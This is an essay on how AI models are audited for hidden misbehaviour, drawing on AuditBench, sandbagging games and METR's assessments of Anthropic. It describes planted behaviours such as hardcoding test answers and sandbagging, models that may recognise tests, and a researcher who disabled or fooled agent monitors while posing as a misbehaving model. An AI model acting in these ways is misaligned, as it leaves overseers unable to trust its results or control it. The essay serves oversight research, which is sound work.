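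The scores also depend on how well the agent used the tools. In some audits it could have the model continue plain text one prompt at a time, but in two thirds of these it never did, which explains much of the bulk version's advantage. It also failed to follow up good leads from the white-box tools. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might get more out of the same information.

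Some tools misled the agent. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and the agent wasted effort investigating these false confessions. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A confession produced by steering is a good example because it looks like direct evidence.

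Sparse autoencoders did help with some behaviors. On one document-trained model skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed it toward AI policy. But it found the behavior in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two bulk black-box tools. Averaged over all behaviors, the autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

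This result is disappointing because Google DeepMind's team had found sparse autoencoders more useful for discovery than for building probes, so the autoencoders should have been well suited to searching for unknown behaviors.

### One base model behind both studies

The two sandbaggers in the final game and all 56 models in the main AuditBench comparison were versions of the same transformer, Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted the behaviors in Qwen 3 14B and released those models for others to study, but they warn that their results on tools may not hold beyond Llama. We can't yet tell from these studies whether the ranking would be the same in another model family, let alone in a state-space or diffusion model.

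The tools differ in how easily an auditor could test them on another model. Chat works on any model that holds a conversation. The sparse autoencoders came from the company Goodfire, which had already published them for Llama 3.3 70B, and an auditor of a different model would have to find or train new ones. Even within the study, Sheshadri and colleagues had to compute separate steering vectors for each of the 56 models, because the same pairs of prompts produced different activity in each.

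Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Earlier work cited in AuditBench found that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A tendency that developed gradually over a long training run could be spread more widely.

### What each level of access allows

"Black-box" and "white-box" are too coarse to describe what the auditors in these studies needed.

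| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Build behavioral profiles, run person-fit checks and hold test conversations |
| Control of the exact text | Start the model's reply, have it continue plain text or write the user's next message |
| Output probabilities | Detect changes in confidence that don't change the answer |
| Weights and activations | Use probes, sparse autoencoders, patching and steering |
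| Permission to train | Bring out hidden abilities, or implant beliefs to separate rival motives |
| Company records and staff | Examine the training process, the monitoring system and incidents in real use |

The best tools in AuditBench count as black-box, but they needed control over the exact text given to the model. With only ordinary chat, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as the access most public interfaces offer, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. A developer could therefore help auditors a good deal, without handing over the weights, by letting them write the start of a reply or turn off the conversation format.

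Output probabilities are another modest addition. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra audits medical prediction models, some with planted flaws, using only a calculator that queries them. For each invented patient, the calculator returns the model's log-odds, which convert directly into a probability. Suppose making a patient ten years older raises the log-odds of disease from 1.0 to 1.4. The probability rises from 73% to 80%, but a model that reported only "yes" or "no" would output "yes" both times, and the auditor would learn nothing about how it uses age.

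The experiment also gives the auditor the weights of two neural networks, neither of which has a planted flaw. That comparison can show whether white-box access leads to more or fewer false alarms, but not whether it helps catch real flaws.

Studies rarely report what an audit costs, but some report the time or tokens used. The final sandbagging game allowed 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours for each, not counting the time auditors spent preparing their methods. In AuditBench, the agent wrote 25,000 tokens per audit, so a developer could afford to run many audits on every new version. Building the tools took extra work, including several rounds of filtering to make the output of the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles short and clear enough for the agent to use.

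### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect and retrain models, and to see information about how developers built and tested them. Auditors who can only query a model can miss rare behaviors and concealed abilities.

The sandbagging game supports this argument for claims that a model lacks an ability. Queries failed to expose a model that imitated a weaker one well, but a small amount of training brought out the hidden ability. AuditBench supports the argument less well, because more varied queries helped more than access to the internals in finding unknown tendencies, at least with current tools and an agent of modest ability.

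Evaluators who can do little more than query a model can reply that they can still reach useful conclusions if they state the limits. For example, in June 2026, METR (2026) used API access, which lets a program send queries to a model, to run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and prioritised information poorly.

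For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. It ran a few tests but based its assessment mainly on known trends and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. In a similar assessment of Mythos 5.2 in the autumn, METR (2026) called that model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers, citing one task it had run itself and more information from Anthropic.

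Ten days of queries therefore added only a little to what the developer had disclosed. An auditor in this position is partly checking whether the developer's account is consistent with a few independent measurements. That is worth doing, but it would not catch a misleading account if the model performed as expected on those few tests. METR was not paid for this work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before METR approved the final text.

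### Access to the company as well as the model

METR has also had much deeper access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, other internal material and written answers, and let it interview staff. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it could test the companies' most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought.

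One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A current model has to do much of that planning in writing, so METR concluded that it would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

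This result concerns the safeguards around a model, so neither a behavioral profile nor a circuit would have produced it. But it still depends on the model being unable to plan such an attack without writing its plans down. If newer models can do more of their reasoning internally, the conclusion will no longer hold, even if the monitors stay the same.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, describes a team of six people with company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are meant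 to see this information and publish reasoned conclusions.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large result of that arrangement, states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator who reads the assessment knows what METR concluded but can't check whether another interpretation of the evidence would have been better.

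### What rules and pledges ask for

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to consider their highest-risk models' propensities as well as capabilities when they assess risk. Auditors need different access to test each. With a few days of queries, an auditor can show that a model has a dangerous ability. To find out how often the model would misuse that ability, the auditor needs a realistic sample of situations, and the best source of those is the developer's own records.

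OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Outsiders can run fixed tests with only query access, but they can see what a model did during training or inside the company only if the developer shares the records.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, one of which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor could be someone who can query a model for ten days or a team working inside the company, and METR's experience suggests the two could support very different claims.

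### Which evidence carried the weight

METR's October review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the clearest view of how an experienced auditor weighs these kinds of evidence. The report, published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely for three broad reasons: the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", severe misalignment that shows up across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably prevent or limit much of the harm.

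Anthropic supports the claim about tendencies by combining several arguments, each weaker than the conclusion. It considers unnoticed misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on how it trained these models, and "unlikely" based on its alignment tests. From these together, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

Combining arguments in this way works if they can fail separately. Suppose two pieces of evidence each reduce the odds of misalignment by a factor of five. If they are independent, together they reduce the odds by a factor of 25. But if both depend on models not recognising tests, and models do recognise them, neither may reduce the odds at all. Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

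Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

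The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers were judging the evidence Anthropic had chosen to present. Deeper access might have changed their view in either direction. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers relied most on a claim about ability, which behavioral tests address more directly than they address motives. A model that can't carry out a complicated sabotage plan is fairly safe whatever its motives are, so an auditor who accepts this claim doesn't have to determine them.

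That argument gets weaker as models improve. Even with its hardest tasks, METR had already been unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, and that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had stopped distinguishing between strong models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time after seeing extensive private data. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning capability threshold.
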